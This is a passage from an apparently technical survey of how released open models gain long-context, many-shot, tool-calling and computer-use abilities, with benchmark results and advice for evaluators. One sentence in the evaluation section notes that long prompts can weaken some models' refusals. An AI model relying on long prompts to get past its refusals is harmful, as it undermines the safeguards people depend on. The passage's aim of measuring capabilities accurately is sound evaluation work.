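Nemotron 3 Super does far better than the extended Llama 2 models, but it is also newer and much larger, and the rule is more lenient in its case because its shortest test was 64,000 tokens. Developers' own windows also vary in quality. At 128,000 tokens, Nemotron 3 Super scored 88.3 on RULER, while the open base models Ling-flash-base-2.0 and GLM-4.5-Air-Base scored 52.0 and 61.7. The Nemotron-3-Nano result has no matching score for the original model, so it doesn't show whether the further training damaged the window, but it is a reason to retest a long window after training a model for another purpose.

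A high RULER score is also less convincing if the developer trained on similar exercises. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) states that NVIDIA used no RULER-style data in the model's long-context stage, which makes its RULER results more informative.

Qiao and colleagues measured how much the amount of long text matters. They trained 109 combinations of model size and data and fitted the formula

log(LongPPL) = A·N^(−α) + Bₛ·Dₛ^(−βₛ) + Bₗ·Dₗ^(−βₗ) + C

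Here N is the number of parameters outside the token embeddings, Dₛ is the number of tokens in short-text training, and Dₗ is the number in long-text training. The other symbols are fitted constants. Each of the first three terms shrinks as its quantity grows, so more long text helps at any model size, though each additional token helps less. The formula predicted results for a model over three times as large as those used to fit it, with an average error below 2%. It can't hold indefinitely, because the fitted C is negative, so with enough parameters and training data the formula would predict a perplexity below 1, which is impossible.

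Their largest model, with 1.22 billion total parameters, kept improving on RULER up to about 100 billion tokens of training at a context length of 32,000 tokens. The researchers then extended versions from different points in that training to 128,000 tokens. They used the same method for each, which took little compute: they raised the RoPE base tenfold and trained on 2.1 billion tokens. The versions trained on more long text before the extension generally did better after it.

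This matters for an open release because an outsider who extends a model inherits the developer's long-text training. The poor results from extending Llama 2, which had a 4,096-token window, may therefore understate what the same effort would achieve with a newer model. This extrapolates from a small model, though, and gains may level off. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that improvements in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B gradually saturated. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Hunyuan's perplexity fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the data helps about equally even though each extra billion tokens helps less than the one before.

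### Many-shot in-context learning

A longer window gives users another way to teach a model. In many-shot in-context learning, they put hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the prompt before a new question. The usual starting point is *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), in which Agarwal, Singh and colleagues found that Google's closed model Gemini 1.5 performed better with many examples than with short prompts on both classification and text generation.

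The examples are part of the input, so no weights change. The model uses attention to draw on the examples relevant to the new question. Software can store the examples' keys and values and reuse them for later questions. Without the examples, the model behaves as it did before.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with open models. Two were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that others had fine-tuned for longer windows, one from Together AI with 32,000 tokens and one from Fu and colleagues with 80,000. The study also included the original Llama 2, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The main task was to assign short texts to categories, such as the purpose of a customer's message to a bank. Each test used 250 questions, and the researchers averaged results over ten random selections of examples.

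The table gives each model's best accuracy. In the last column, a simple search program picked examples with words in common with each question.

| Dataset | Categories | Original, 4K | Extended, 32K | Extended, 80K | Original, 4K, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
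| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

For the 80,000-token model, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. On tasks with more categories, accuracy generally kept improving up to a larger number of examples. The model reached 95% of its best accuracy with 75 examples on TREC but needed 1,000 on Clinic-150. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning never beat prompting on Clinic-150. On most datasets, though, full fine-tuning was the most accurate method when it could use far more examples than fit in the window.

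A long window isn't always necessary. The last column shows that the original model with well-chosen examples beat the 80,000-token model with random examples on four of the five datasets. In another experiment, Bertsch and colleagues prevented most examples from attending to distant ones, while the final question could still attend to all of them. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. The model therefore seems mostly to look up relevant examples rather than work out a general rule from the whole set, which may explain why well-chosen examples can make up for a shorter window.

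This may also explain a result in the controlled study. YaRN did poorly on RULER at 32,768 tokens but scored 75.0 on the many-example task, almost the same as PI. Looking up similar examples apparently puts less demand on the context window than RULER does, so a model can fail a test of effective length and still learn from a long prompt.

### Where more examples stop helping

Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then flatten as they added examples to the prompt, with no significant decline, but later studies have found declines on other tasks. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B, which had improved with long prompts in the earlier study, peaked at 256 examples on another task, QNLI. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a sharp drop beyond 900 examples,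 whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

On other tasks, performance levels off much earlier. Gemini models stopped improving at around 10 examples on the algebra problems in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), and most results got worse beyond 50. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of mathematics from examples alone. GPT-5 improved up to about 32 examples, while two small Qwen2.5 models failed to learn.

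Long prompts seem to help most when the examples supply information specific to the task, such as how a bank sorts its messages. They help less when the model already knows the subject or has to discover a rule. Extra examples can also hurt performance. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) attributes some losses to more frequent formatting errors.

The useful part of a long prompt may also be small. *From Few to Many* (2025) shows that a few well-chosen examples can match or beat the full set, and the cheat-sheet method replaces the examples with a much shorter summary. Limiting the context window therefore does little to stop people from teaching a model through its prompt.

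### What short tests can miss

An evaluator who gives a model few or no examples may conclude that it lacks a skill that a longer prompt would teach it. The 36.8-point gain shows how large this error can be, though mostly for classification. It is much less clear that examples can teach a long practical procedure, so evaluators shouldn't assume a similar gain in, say, laboratory planning.

Accuracy can peak and then fall as examples are added, so a single test with the fullest possible prompt could also underestimate the model's accuracy. It is better to try several numbers of examples, perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000, with both random and chosen examples, and to report the best result. If outsiders could cheaply extend the window, the evaluator should repeat the test on an extended version. Long prompts can also weaken some models' refusals, so results from short prompts may not hold for long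 ones.

Window length matters for agents too, because the context holds the record of what they have done. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens in its coding tests. With a shorter window, the harness would have to discard or summarise part of a long record, or stop the task. Qiao and colleagues found that more long-text training generally improved their small model's results on search and tool-use tasks, although the scores fluctuated. Extending a released model's window may therefore make it a better agent, even without training on agent tasks.

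## Teaching a released model to call tools

An agent can act only by writing structured requests that its harness carries out. Writing these requests is known as function calling. A model can sometimes do it from instructions in the prompt, without special training, but training makes it much more reliable. In 2023 outsiders had to supply that training, but most leading open models of 2026 already have it at release. Outsiders now mainly add particular tools, better harnesses and specialised skills.

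### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user wants a seat on the first train from Leeds to York after two o'clock.

1. The harness puts a description of each tool in the prompt, such as `find_train(from: text, to: text, after: time)`, "finds the next departure", and `reserve(train_id: text, seats: number)`, "reserves seats".
2. The model writes `find_train(from="Leeds", to="York", after="14:00")` and stops.
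3. The harness recognises this as a request, checks it against the description and runs the timetable program.
4. The harness adds the result, `train_id="K218", departs="14:12"`, to the context and runs the model again.
5. The model copies the identifier into a second request, `reserve(train_id="K218", seats=1)`, and the harness carries it out and returns a confirmation.
6. The model writes an ordinary sentence with no request in it, so the harness shows it to the user and ends the loop.

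The notation for tool calling varies between models and is set by each model's chat template. The Hugging Face template for Context-1, a search agent built on gpt-oss-20b, presents each tool as a typed function under a comment describing it. The software that runs the model needs a matching parser to find the calls in its output. With the wrong parser, the software treats a correct call as ordinary text and doesn't run the tool.

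### Gorilla, ToolLLM and Hermes 2 Pro

Gorilla, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned in 2023, was an early attempt to stop models from making up functions. According to the benchmark site Steel, it wrote correct calls more often than GPT-4. When a search program added current documentation to the prompt, Gorilla invented fewer functions and could adapt to changes in the documentation.

ToolLLM, from the same year, used more than 16,000 real online services. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) takes its training tools from ToolLLM's collection, but has an 8-billion-parameter language model simulate the tools' responses, which avoids the cost of running thousands of real services.

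For Hermes 2 Pro (2024), Nous Research trained Mistral and Llama models to write tool calls in a fixed notation. The notation was still in use in 2026, when *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* used a parser named after Hermes to read the calls of Qwen3 models.

### Preparing the training examples

A developer first collects examples of requests, tool descriptions and correct calls, or generates them, usually with a stronger model. The developer then runs the calls and discards those that fail. If a task has a measurable result, the developer can also score the whole attempt. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3.5 models attempt 48 travel-planning tasks 8 or 12 times each, scored the plans with a program, and kept up to three good attempts per task. This left only 82 attempts for the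 4-billion-parameter model and 98 for the 9-billion one, but training on them was enough for a large improvement.

During training, the loss should count only the tokens that the model has to write. The user's words and the tools' results stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them, because that would train it to make up tool results. Tian and colleagues trained this way and treated each of the model's steps as a separate example.

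The examples also need to include cases where no tool fits. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on 60,000 function-calling examples made small models better at choosing a function but worse at detecting when none was suitable. It added 7,500 examples with the right function removed and an empty list as the correct answer. Increasing the share of these examples improved abstention but made function calling worse. In a test on one small model, the best share was about 10%, though this probably depends on the model and the data.

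A model that has learned to use `fetch_data` to query a database may choose any function called `fetch_data`, even one that does something else. To prevent this in Hammer, Lin and colleagues also replaced function and parameter names with random strings, in both the descriptions and the correct answers, so the model had to read the descriptions. Heavier masking of names slowed learning on tasks like those in the training data but improved results on a different benchmark.

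Hammer training raised the average score for choosing the right function with the right arguments from 59.8 to 76.2 for Qwen2-7B, and from 45.7 to 74.9 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. Some of this gain probably comes from familiarity with the output format, since the untrained models had to follow a format described in the prompt. xLAM-7B, which Salesforce trained from the same DeepSeek family on the original 60,000 examples, is a fairer comparison. It scored 67.7, so masking and the no-fit examples may account for about seven points of Hammer's gain on the DeepSeek model.

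### Reinforcement learning over whole tasks

A tool call can match the training examples and still not help complete the task. To train for results, a developer lets the model work through a whole task and rewards it according to the outcome. Chroma, a search database company, trained Context-1 this way (Chroma, 2026). Context-1 searches a document collection and passes the relevant documents to another model, which writes the answer. Its four tools search the collection, match a text pattern, read a document and remove passages from the context.

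Training began with imitation. Chroma recorded larger models, such as Kimi K2.5, doing the same job and fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on mostly successful records. It then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA. Each step used 128 questions with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 searches. The method compares attempts at the same question by calculating

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − r̄) / σ

where rⱼ is the reward for attempt j, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive A makes the attempt's tokens more probable, and a negative A makes them less so. If one attempt earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the successful one gets 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If all eight earn the same, there is nothing to learn, and Chroma discarded the group. This wastes a lot of computation. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and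 RL Training*, found that up to 80% of prompts gave no signal in their own tool-calling runs.

Chroma rewarded the model mainly for returning the right documents. At first the reward gave 16 times as much weight to finding all of them as to leaving out irrelevant ones, and later four times as much. The model also earned credit for relevant documents it came across and then dropped. Without that credit, it could settle into making one or two broad searches and stopping.

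Training levelled off after about 230 steps. The share of tasks in which the returned documents contained the answer rose from 54.1% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.8% after training, and the number of calls per turn rose from 1.52 to 2.56. On email searches, which Chroma left out of the reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 of the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

Chroma's claim to rival the best closed models is weaker. Its main comparison held the closed models to the same tight context limit as Context-1, which often made them stop early. When Chroma raised the limit from 24,000 to 200,000 tokens and removed the pruning tool, GPT-5.2's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, rose from 0.82 to 0.94. A single run of Context-1 scored 0.87. According to its model card, Context-1 also won't reproduce the reported results without Chroma's harness,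 which was not public at release.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, describes the most widely used test of tool calling. For single calls, the software converts the model's output into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code. It then compares the function name and the arguments' names, types and values with the expected answer. The software doesn't need to run the functions, so the test can cover thousands of them. *MAD-OPD* (2026) lists the main variants: one available function, a choice among several, and several calls at once. In abstention tests, none of the functions suits the request, so the model should make no call.

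The multi-step tasks run in simulated systems, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* explains that the software checks both the final state of the system and the path of calls leading to it. Some tasks leave out a necessary function or piece of information, and others add a lot of text. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) notes that a turn requiring a call fails if the model produces no call that the software can read, whatever else it writes.

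The Gorilla project, which runs the leaderboard, added multi-step tasks in September 2024 and tests of web search and memory in July 2025. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, the newer agent tests now make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%. Two groups of single-call tests and the abstention tests count for 10% each. A model that passed all the single-call and abstention tests but failed everything else would score 30, so overall scores from 2024 and 2026 aren't comparable. In late October 2026, the 56 model variants that LLM Reference tracks scored between 7.2 and 77.5.

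Small differences in setup can also change a BFCL score. Liu and colleagues gained 6 to 8 points on multi-turn tasks by passing earlier turns in the model's own chat format instead of pasting them all into one message. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context added another 2 to 5 points.

### Before and after on the same backbone

The most useful evidence about training comes from testing the same backbone before and after it. Recent examples include *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which used reinforcement learning with working tools, and *ProCredit* (2026), which trained two small models on AppWorld, another tool benchmark, then tested them on BFCL. The table gives scores in per cent.

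| Backbone | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Search, answer found | 54.1 | 79.8 | Chroma |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL multi-turn | 18.8 | 29.0 | *Synthesize and Reward* |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn | 26.0 | 26.9 | *Synthesize and Reward* |
| Qwen3-4B | ACEBench, overall | 65.4 | 77.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 E4B | BFCL, missing function | 0.0 | 15.6 | *PROOF-Gen* |
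| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | BFCL, missing function | 11.7 | 31.7 | *PROOF-Gen* |
| 4B model | BFCL multi-turn | 52.4 | 53.0 | *ProCredit* |
| 9B model | BFCL multi-turn | 52.3 | 53.8 | *ProCredit* |

Gains are largest when the training resembles the test and the model starts out weak. The two models in *ProCredit* learned to use AppWorld's tools without getting noticeably better or worse at using BFCL's. Their starting scores are about twice those of the older Qwen3 models. The setups differ, but the higher starting scores fit the shift towards training models to use tools before release.

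A model can improve overall while getting worse at some tasks. In *PROOF-Gen*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by 20 points at noticing a missing function, but its score on tasks with long inputs fell from 28.3% to 21.1%. Training on poor examples can also make a model worse. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 700 ordinary multi-turn examples, its multi-turn score fell from 22.7% to 15.9%.

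The number of training examples also matters. Training on 2,600 examples raised the ACEBench score only from 65.4% to 66.0%. The 12.1-point gain came from a second run on 6,000 examples.

### Separating training, harness and tools

Comparing scores before and after training can overstate the effect of training if the prompt also changed. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions to BFCL's default prompt, which raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7% to 37.2% without any training. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 39.4%. Of the total gain of 16.7 points, 14.5 came from the prompt and 2.2 from training.

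In a fuller experiment, Tian and colleagues started with a simple harness. They had Kimi K3 read records of failed attempts and propose changes to the harness's prompts, rules and tools, and kept the changes that passed a test. They then trained a LoRA on good attempts made in the improved harness, and tested each combination of weights and harness on 72 travel-planning tasks that neither process had used. Scores run from 0 to 1, and most differences below 0.035 are within the noise.

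| Weights | Harness | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Original | Improved | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| With LoRA | Original | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| With LoRA | Improved | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Training and the improved harness each raised the score by about 0.13 on their own. For the smaller model, the two together added 0.215, less than the sum of the separate gains. For the larger model, they added no more than either did alone, presumably because the LoRA had learned much of the same behaviour from attempts made in the improved harness. As a control, Tian and colleagues trained the larger model on the same attempts with the answers shuffled, and its score fell well below the original, so the gain came from the content of the examples.

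In the same study, the smaller model's improved harness included three tools that Kimi K3 had invented. Removing only those tools lowered the score by 0.090, and removing a file of lessons from earlier attempts lowered it by 0.120. The parts interact, so these losses can't be added up, but the new tools clearly accounted for a large part of the harness gain. A cleaner design would test every combination of the tools, as *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) does with three tools for writing formal mathematics.

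The improved harness mostly helped the smaller model finish tasks. The share of tasks on which the model delivered a plan rose from 55% to 90%, but on tasks it completed both with the full harness and without any of the added parts, the harness hardly improved its plans. The larger model already finished nearly every task. Some of its attempts ended in a poor plan without a loop or other fault along the way, and training cut the share of such attempts from 28% to 5%.

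Training can't build some harness gains into a model's weights. When Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment on web tasks, the most effective harness change was keeping two recent pages in the context instead of one. Training on the resulting attempts didn't reproduce the gain, because a model that sees only one page still lacks the information on the other.

Whether the harness is changed before or after training also matters. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on text-based household tasks with harnesses that gave different amounts of guidance. With one training method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.5 points higher when it trained in the most informative harness than when it trained in the sparsest one and switched to the most informative one afterwards. An outsider who can retrain a model for a new harness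 may therefore gain much more than one who only swaps the harness.

### How much the harness matters for current models

Estimates of how much the harness affects success rates range from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. At the low end, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. If about half the attempts succeed, this corresponds to a typical spread of roughly 3 percentage points between harnesses and 8 between models. One harness offered only a command line, while the others had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The extra tools evidently did little to improve success, perhaps because a capable model can do the same things from the command line. They did affect token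 use, with Kimi K3 using 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the command line alone and 1.3 million in one of the other harnesses.

At the high end, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% with a programming harness to 34% with a general-purpose one, and a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites differences of up to 44 points for small coding models.

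These results are compatible if an unsuitable harness can ruin a score while several good ones produce similar scores. Stronger models also seem to depend less on the harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a more elaborate harness helped intermediate DeepSeek models but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with a minimal one. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* mentions a comparison in which harness gains grew with capability on open-ended programming work.

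A model may work better in some harnesses than in others because of its training before release. In *AgencyBench* (2026), the open models GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 improved by 10.6% and 8.6% when they ran in Anthropic's agent harness, and the paper suggests that their developers may have trained them for it.

A higher average success rate also doesn't always mean that an agent can solve a wider range of problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised harness that raised success on the first attempt but left the agent less able to solve the harder problems. To find the limit of what a model can do, an evaluator should therefore try more than one harness and allow repeated attempts.

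More training doesn't always help. *RSIGym* (2026), which has AI agents try to improve other models, reports one programming run in which training raised the score from 0.344 to 0.600 with the harness unchanged. But in eight of ten comparisons between two trained versions, the more heavily trained one did worse.

### How tool calls fail

Models still invent functions, especially when the tools change after training. Kim and colleagues merged 13 household tools into 5 without changing what they did. The new way to walk to a shelf was `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="shelf 1")`, but one trained model wrote `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which was in neither set of tools. After training in the sparsest harness, 81.2% of the model's calls were invalid, compared with 4.3% after training with full descriptions of each tool. With another training method, the model trained in the sparsest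 harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks with the new tools, while the untrained model succeeded on 13.5%. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of tools can therefore make a model worse at using others, which Hammer's masking is meant to prevent.

Wrong arguments are harder to catch because the harness may accept the call. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one function takes a time limit as a number of seconds and another takes it as text such as "10s". Hammer-7B averaged 89.7 for choosing the right function but 76.2 when the arguments also had to be right.

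A model may also call a tool when it should do nothing or ask a question. In September 2024, the Mistral version of Hermes 2 Pro correctly abstained in only 38.6% of the BFCL cases where no available tool fit the request. The problem persists in small models. In *PROOF-Gen*, Gemma 4 E4B passed none of the missing-function tasks before extra training. A needless search does little harm, but a needless payment or deletion may be impossible to undo.

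Errors build up over many steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and errors were independent, a 20-step task would succeed only 36% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because a wrong call changes everything that follows and an error message may help the model recover. The drop is still large in practice. With the default prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 83.9% on BFCL's single-turn tests and 22.7% on its multi-turn ones.

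Agents often keep working on a task they are failing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as a successful one by the same model in the same harness. Before Tian and colleagues improved the harness, 64% of the smaller model's attempts on their development tasks failed by repeating calls or running out of steps. A harness can detect repeated calls and intervene, so an agent that loops in a release test may do much better with a better harness.

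## Making a released model operate a computer

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can use programs that weren't designed for a model to control. Building one requires combining image input, tool calls and a record of the steps already taken in one system.

### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation.

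1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction.
2. The model finds the second-to-last slide in the side panel and writes an action, such as `click(x=112, y=640)`.
3. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and adds it to the context.
5. The model checks that the slide is selected and writes the next action.
6. When both copies appear on the screen, the model writes `terminate("success")`.

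Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, use twelve kinds of action, from clicking and typing to waiting and ending the task.

A model needs vision, tool use and long context together to operate a computer. Without image input, it can write a valid click but doesn't know where the button is. Without tool calls, it can only tell the user where to click. Without a history of its earlier steps, it can see a half-edited presentation but can't tell which changes it made itself.

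Screenshots also fill the context quickly. If the encoder uses 14-pixel patches and the projector merges them 2 × 2, a 1920 × 1080 screen takes up about 2,600 tokens. The context window of gpt-oss-120b would hold about 49 such screenshots, and Llama 2's original window would hold only one.

Builders therefore discard old images. OpenCUA's agents keep three screenshots by default. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes an agent that keeps up to 20. Beyond that limit, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short text placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps. Removing images in blocks leaves the start of the prompt unchanged for several steps, so the software can reuse its stored keys and values.

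### GUI grounding

Graphical user interface (GUI) grounding means finding the screen coordinates of the element an instruction refers to. A training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction such as "open the export menu", and the position of the correct element. Builders can collect these examples easily because operating systems and browsers keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. Wang and colleagues extracted 189,000 examples from such trees and added existing public datasets.

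Resolution matters more for operating a computer than for describing a picture, because a small icon can disappear when the software shrinks the screenshot. In the OpenCUA experiments, Qwen2-VL was limited to 829,440 pixels per image, 40% of a 1920 × 1080 screen, while Qwen2.5-VL could take over 12 million. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test with high-resolution professional software, the 7-billion-parameter agent built on Qwen2-VL scored 23.7% and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL scored 50.0%. The Qwen2.5-VL agent also had much more training, so resolution doesn't explain the whole difference.

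Examples of single clicks don't teach a model to carry out a whole task, so Wang and colleagues published recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, with an average of 18.6 steps per task. They paired each click with a frame from before the pointer began to move, because a later frame would show the pointer already on the target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning that might have led to each action. Training on 27,000 recordings without this reasoning gave a success rate of only 4.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The full recipe reached 18.5% with a similar number of recordings, but it also changed the history format and data mix.

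### An unfinished clicking projector for GLM-5.2

Most builders of computer-use agents start with a backbone that already accepts images. 0xSero's *fable-glm-vision* instead tries to teach the text model GLM-5.2 to click, using Baseten's method of training only a projector. The projector normalises each vector from the Kimi K2.6 encoder and applies two linear layers:

2,304 + (1,152 × 6,144 + 6,144) + (6,144 × 6,144 + 6,144) = 44,841,216 parameters

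Unlike Baseten's, it doesn't merge patches, so a screenshot of the same size takes up four times as many tokens.

The training data are about 30,800 examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and a click. The model must answer as `click(start_box=[x,y])`, with both coordinates scaled from 0 to 999. When 0xSero published the projector, it had trained for about 800 steps in batches of 64, or 1.7 passes through the data, and had not shown the sharp drop in loss that Baseten saw around step 900.

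0xSero gives no click accuracy for this version. The projector's output varies about 2,000 times as much across an image as an untrained projector's, which is evidence of progress. The projector evidently preserves differences between parts of the screen, but GLM-5.2 may still be unable to work out positions from them.

A later version, *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), does have a click test. It continues from step 750 of the screenshot training, with another 1,000 steps on a mixture in which about a quarter of the examples are screenshots. On 50 test screenshots, the model wrote a valid click 46 times, and its average distance from the target was 564 units. That is no better than chance, since two random points on this grid are about 521 units apart on average. A program that always clicked the centre would miss evenly spread targets by about 382 units. The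 documentation nevertheless concludes that the clicks land in the right general region.

Four of the 46 clicks landed within 100 units of the target, compared with the one or two expected from random clicking. That could be a faint sign of grounding, or the model may have learned where buttons usually are. The high share of valid clicks is also weak evidence of vision, since a language model can learn the format without using the image.

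These results don't show that the method fails, either, because training was unfinished and the project used a reduced backbone, with compressed weights and only 32 of GLM-5.2's 256 experts. To settle the question, someone would have to finish training on the full backbone and compare the model's clicks on the correct screenshots with its clicks on mismatched ones.

### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

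*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whole computer tasks. It has 369 tasks in real applications on a virtual Ubuntu machine, though many evaluators leave out eight that need Google Drive. One script sets up each task and another checks the final state of the machine, so the agent gets credit however it reached the result. In the original evaluation, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%.

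In July 2025 the same group released OSWorld-Verified, which corrected many tasks and scripts. The group also began running submitted agents itself under uniform settings. Scores from before and after this update aren't comparable.

Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed every task in the benchmark and found that most need fewer than ten actions and about 10% have serious errors. For example, one task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", but the checking script accepts any reduction. About 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. A text-only model with a terminal could therefore attempt a good part of the benchmark without any retrofit.

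Setups also differ between evaluations on the same benchmark. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) runs OSWorld-Verified with a shell and a file editor added, while many other agents have only the mouse and keyboard.

XLANG Lab released the successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks take more than 250 agent steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Epoch AI notes that a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task across the 108 tasks. The benchmark reports how many tasks an agent completes and a partial score for the checkpoints it passes.

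### Open agents from SeeClick to Holo

The first open projects focused on grounding. In early 2024, SeeClick trained Qwen-VL on about a million examples, mostly of interface elements and their positions. Later that year, OS-ATLAS applied the same approach to InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL with more than 13 million elements. These models could find a button, but a larger model often had to plan the task.

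In January 2025, ByteDance introduced UI-TARS, a single model that both plans and clicks, made by training Qwen2-VL on roughly 50 billion tokens. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the 72-billion-parameter version at 27.1%. UI-TARS-2 reached 53.1% in October 2025.

The next agents can be compared with the released models they were built on. OpenCUA trained several released models on recorded tasks, grounding examples and general data. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models to choose between clicking and running code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first attempted automatically generated tasks, and the training data combined about 31,000 samples from its successful attempts with 40,000 general examples.

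| Agent | Backbone | Added training | Backbone score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | Kimi-VL-A3B | 20 billion tokens | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | About 95 billion tokens | 3.9 | 34.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 266 billion tokens | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| OS-Helix-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71,000 samples | 42.8 | 57.3 |
| OS-Helix-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 71,000 samples | 46.5 | 62.8 |
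| OS-Helix-27B-RL | Qwen3.5-27B | The same, then reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 66.4 |

All scores are percentages on OSWorld-Verified. The OpenCUA rows come from the official runs, which allowed up to 100 steps per task. The OS-Helix rows allow a cleaner comparison because Yang and colleagues ran each backbone and agent in the same harness, with code available to both and a limit of 50 steps.

The released models changed more than the agents built on them. In 2025, developers outside the lab that released a model had to teach it almost everything about operating a computer. By 2026, Qwen3.5-27B could complete nearly half the tasks without further training, and further training added 16 to 20 points.

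That gain can require little data and computing. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on Claude's attempts at only 800 tasks, its score rose from 46.5% to 58.8%. Training on attempts by the open model Kimi K2.5 at the same tasks raised it to 54.0%. Reinforcement learning without these demonstrations raised it only to 48.2%, so most of the gain came from copying a stronger agent. OpenCUA's smallest run took 10 hours on 96 A100 processors, though OpenCUA-72B needed 480 processors.

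The strongest of these open agents is Holo3, from H Company. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) describes training on synthetic demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, using websites that coding agents had built for practice. The company has not published the amount of data. H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B* (2026) names the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the backbone. The agent averaged 80.4% over two official runs, against 57.3% for the OS-Helix agent of the same size. Part of that gap may come from Holo3's limit of 100 steps instead of 50, but OS-Helix's score clearly underestimates what outsiders can achieve with this architecture.

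H Company reports in *Holotron 3 Nano* that it has since applied its methods to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni model. The company says its newer open-weight model, Holo4, can click, run code and call other programs in a single task.

### Combining separate parts

A system can also combine abilities from separate models. On the official leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 51.0% when a 7-billion-parameter grounding model, Jedi-7B, supplied the click positions. With a limit of 15 steps, the scores were 9.1% and 42.4%. Some of the gain may be due to better prompts in the combined system, but o3 could evidently plan many tasks that it failed alone. An evaluator who tests only the released model would miss this ability, and someone other than the model's developer can supply the grounding model.

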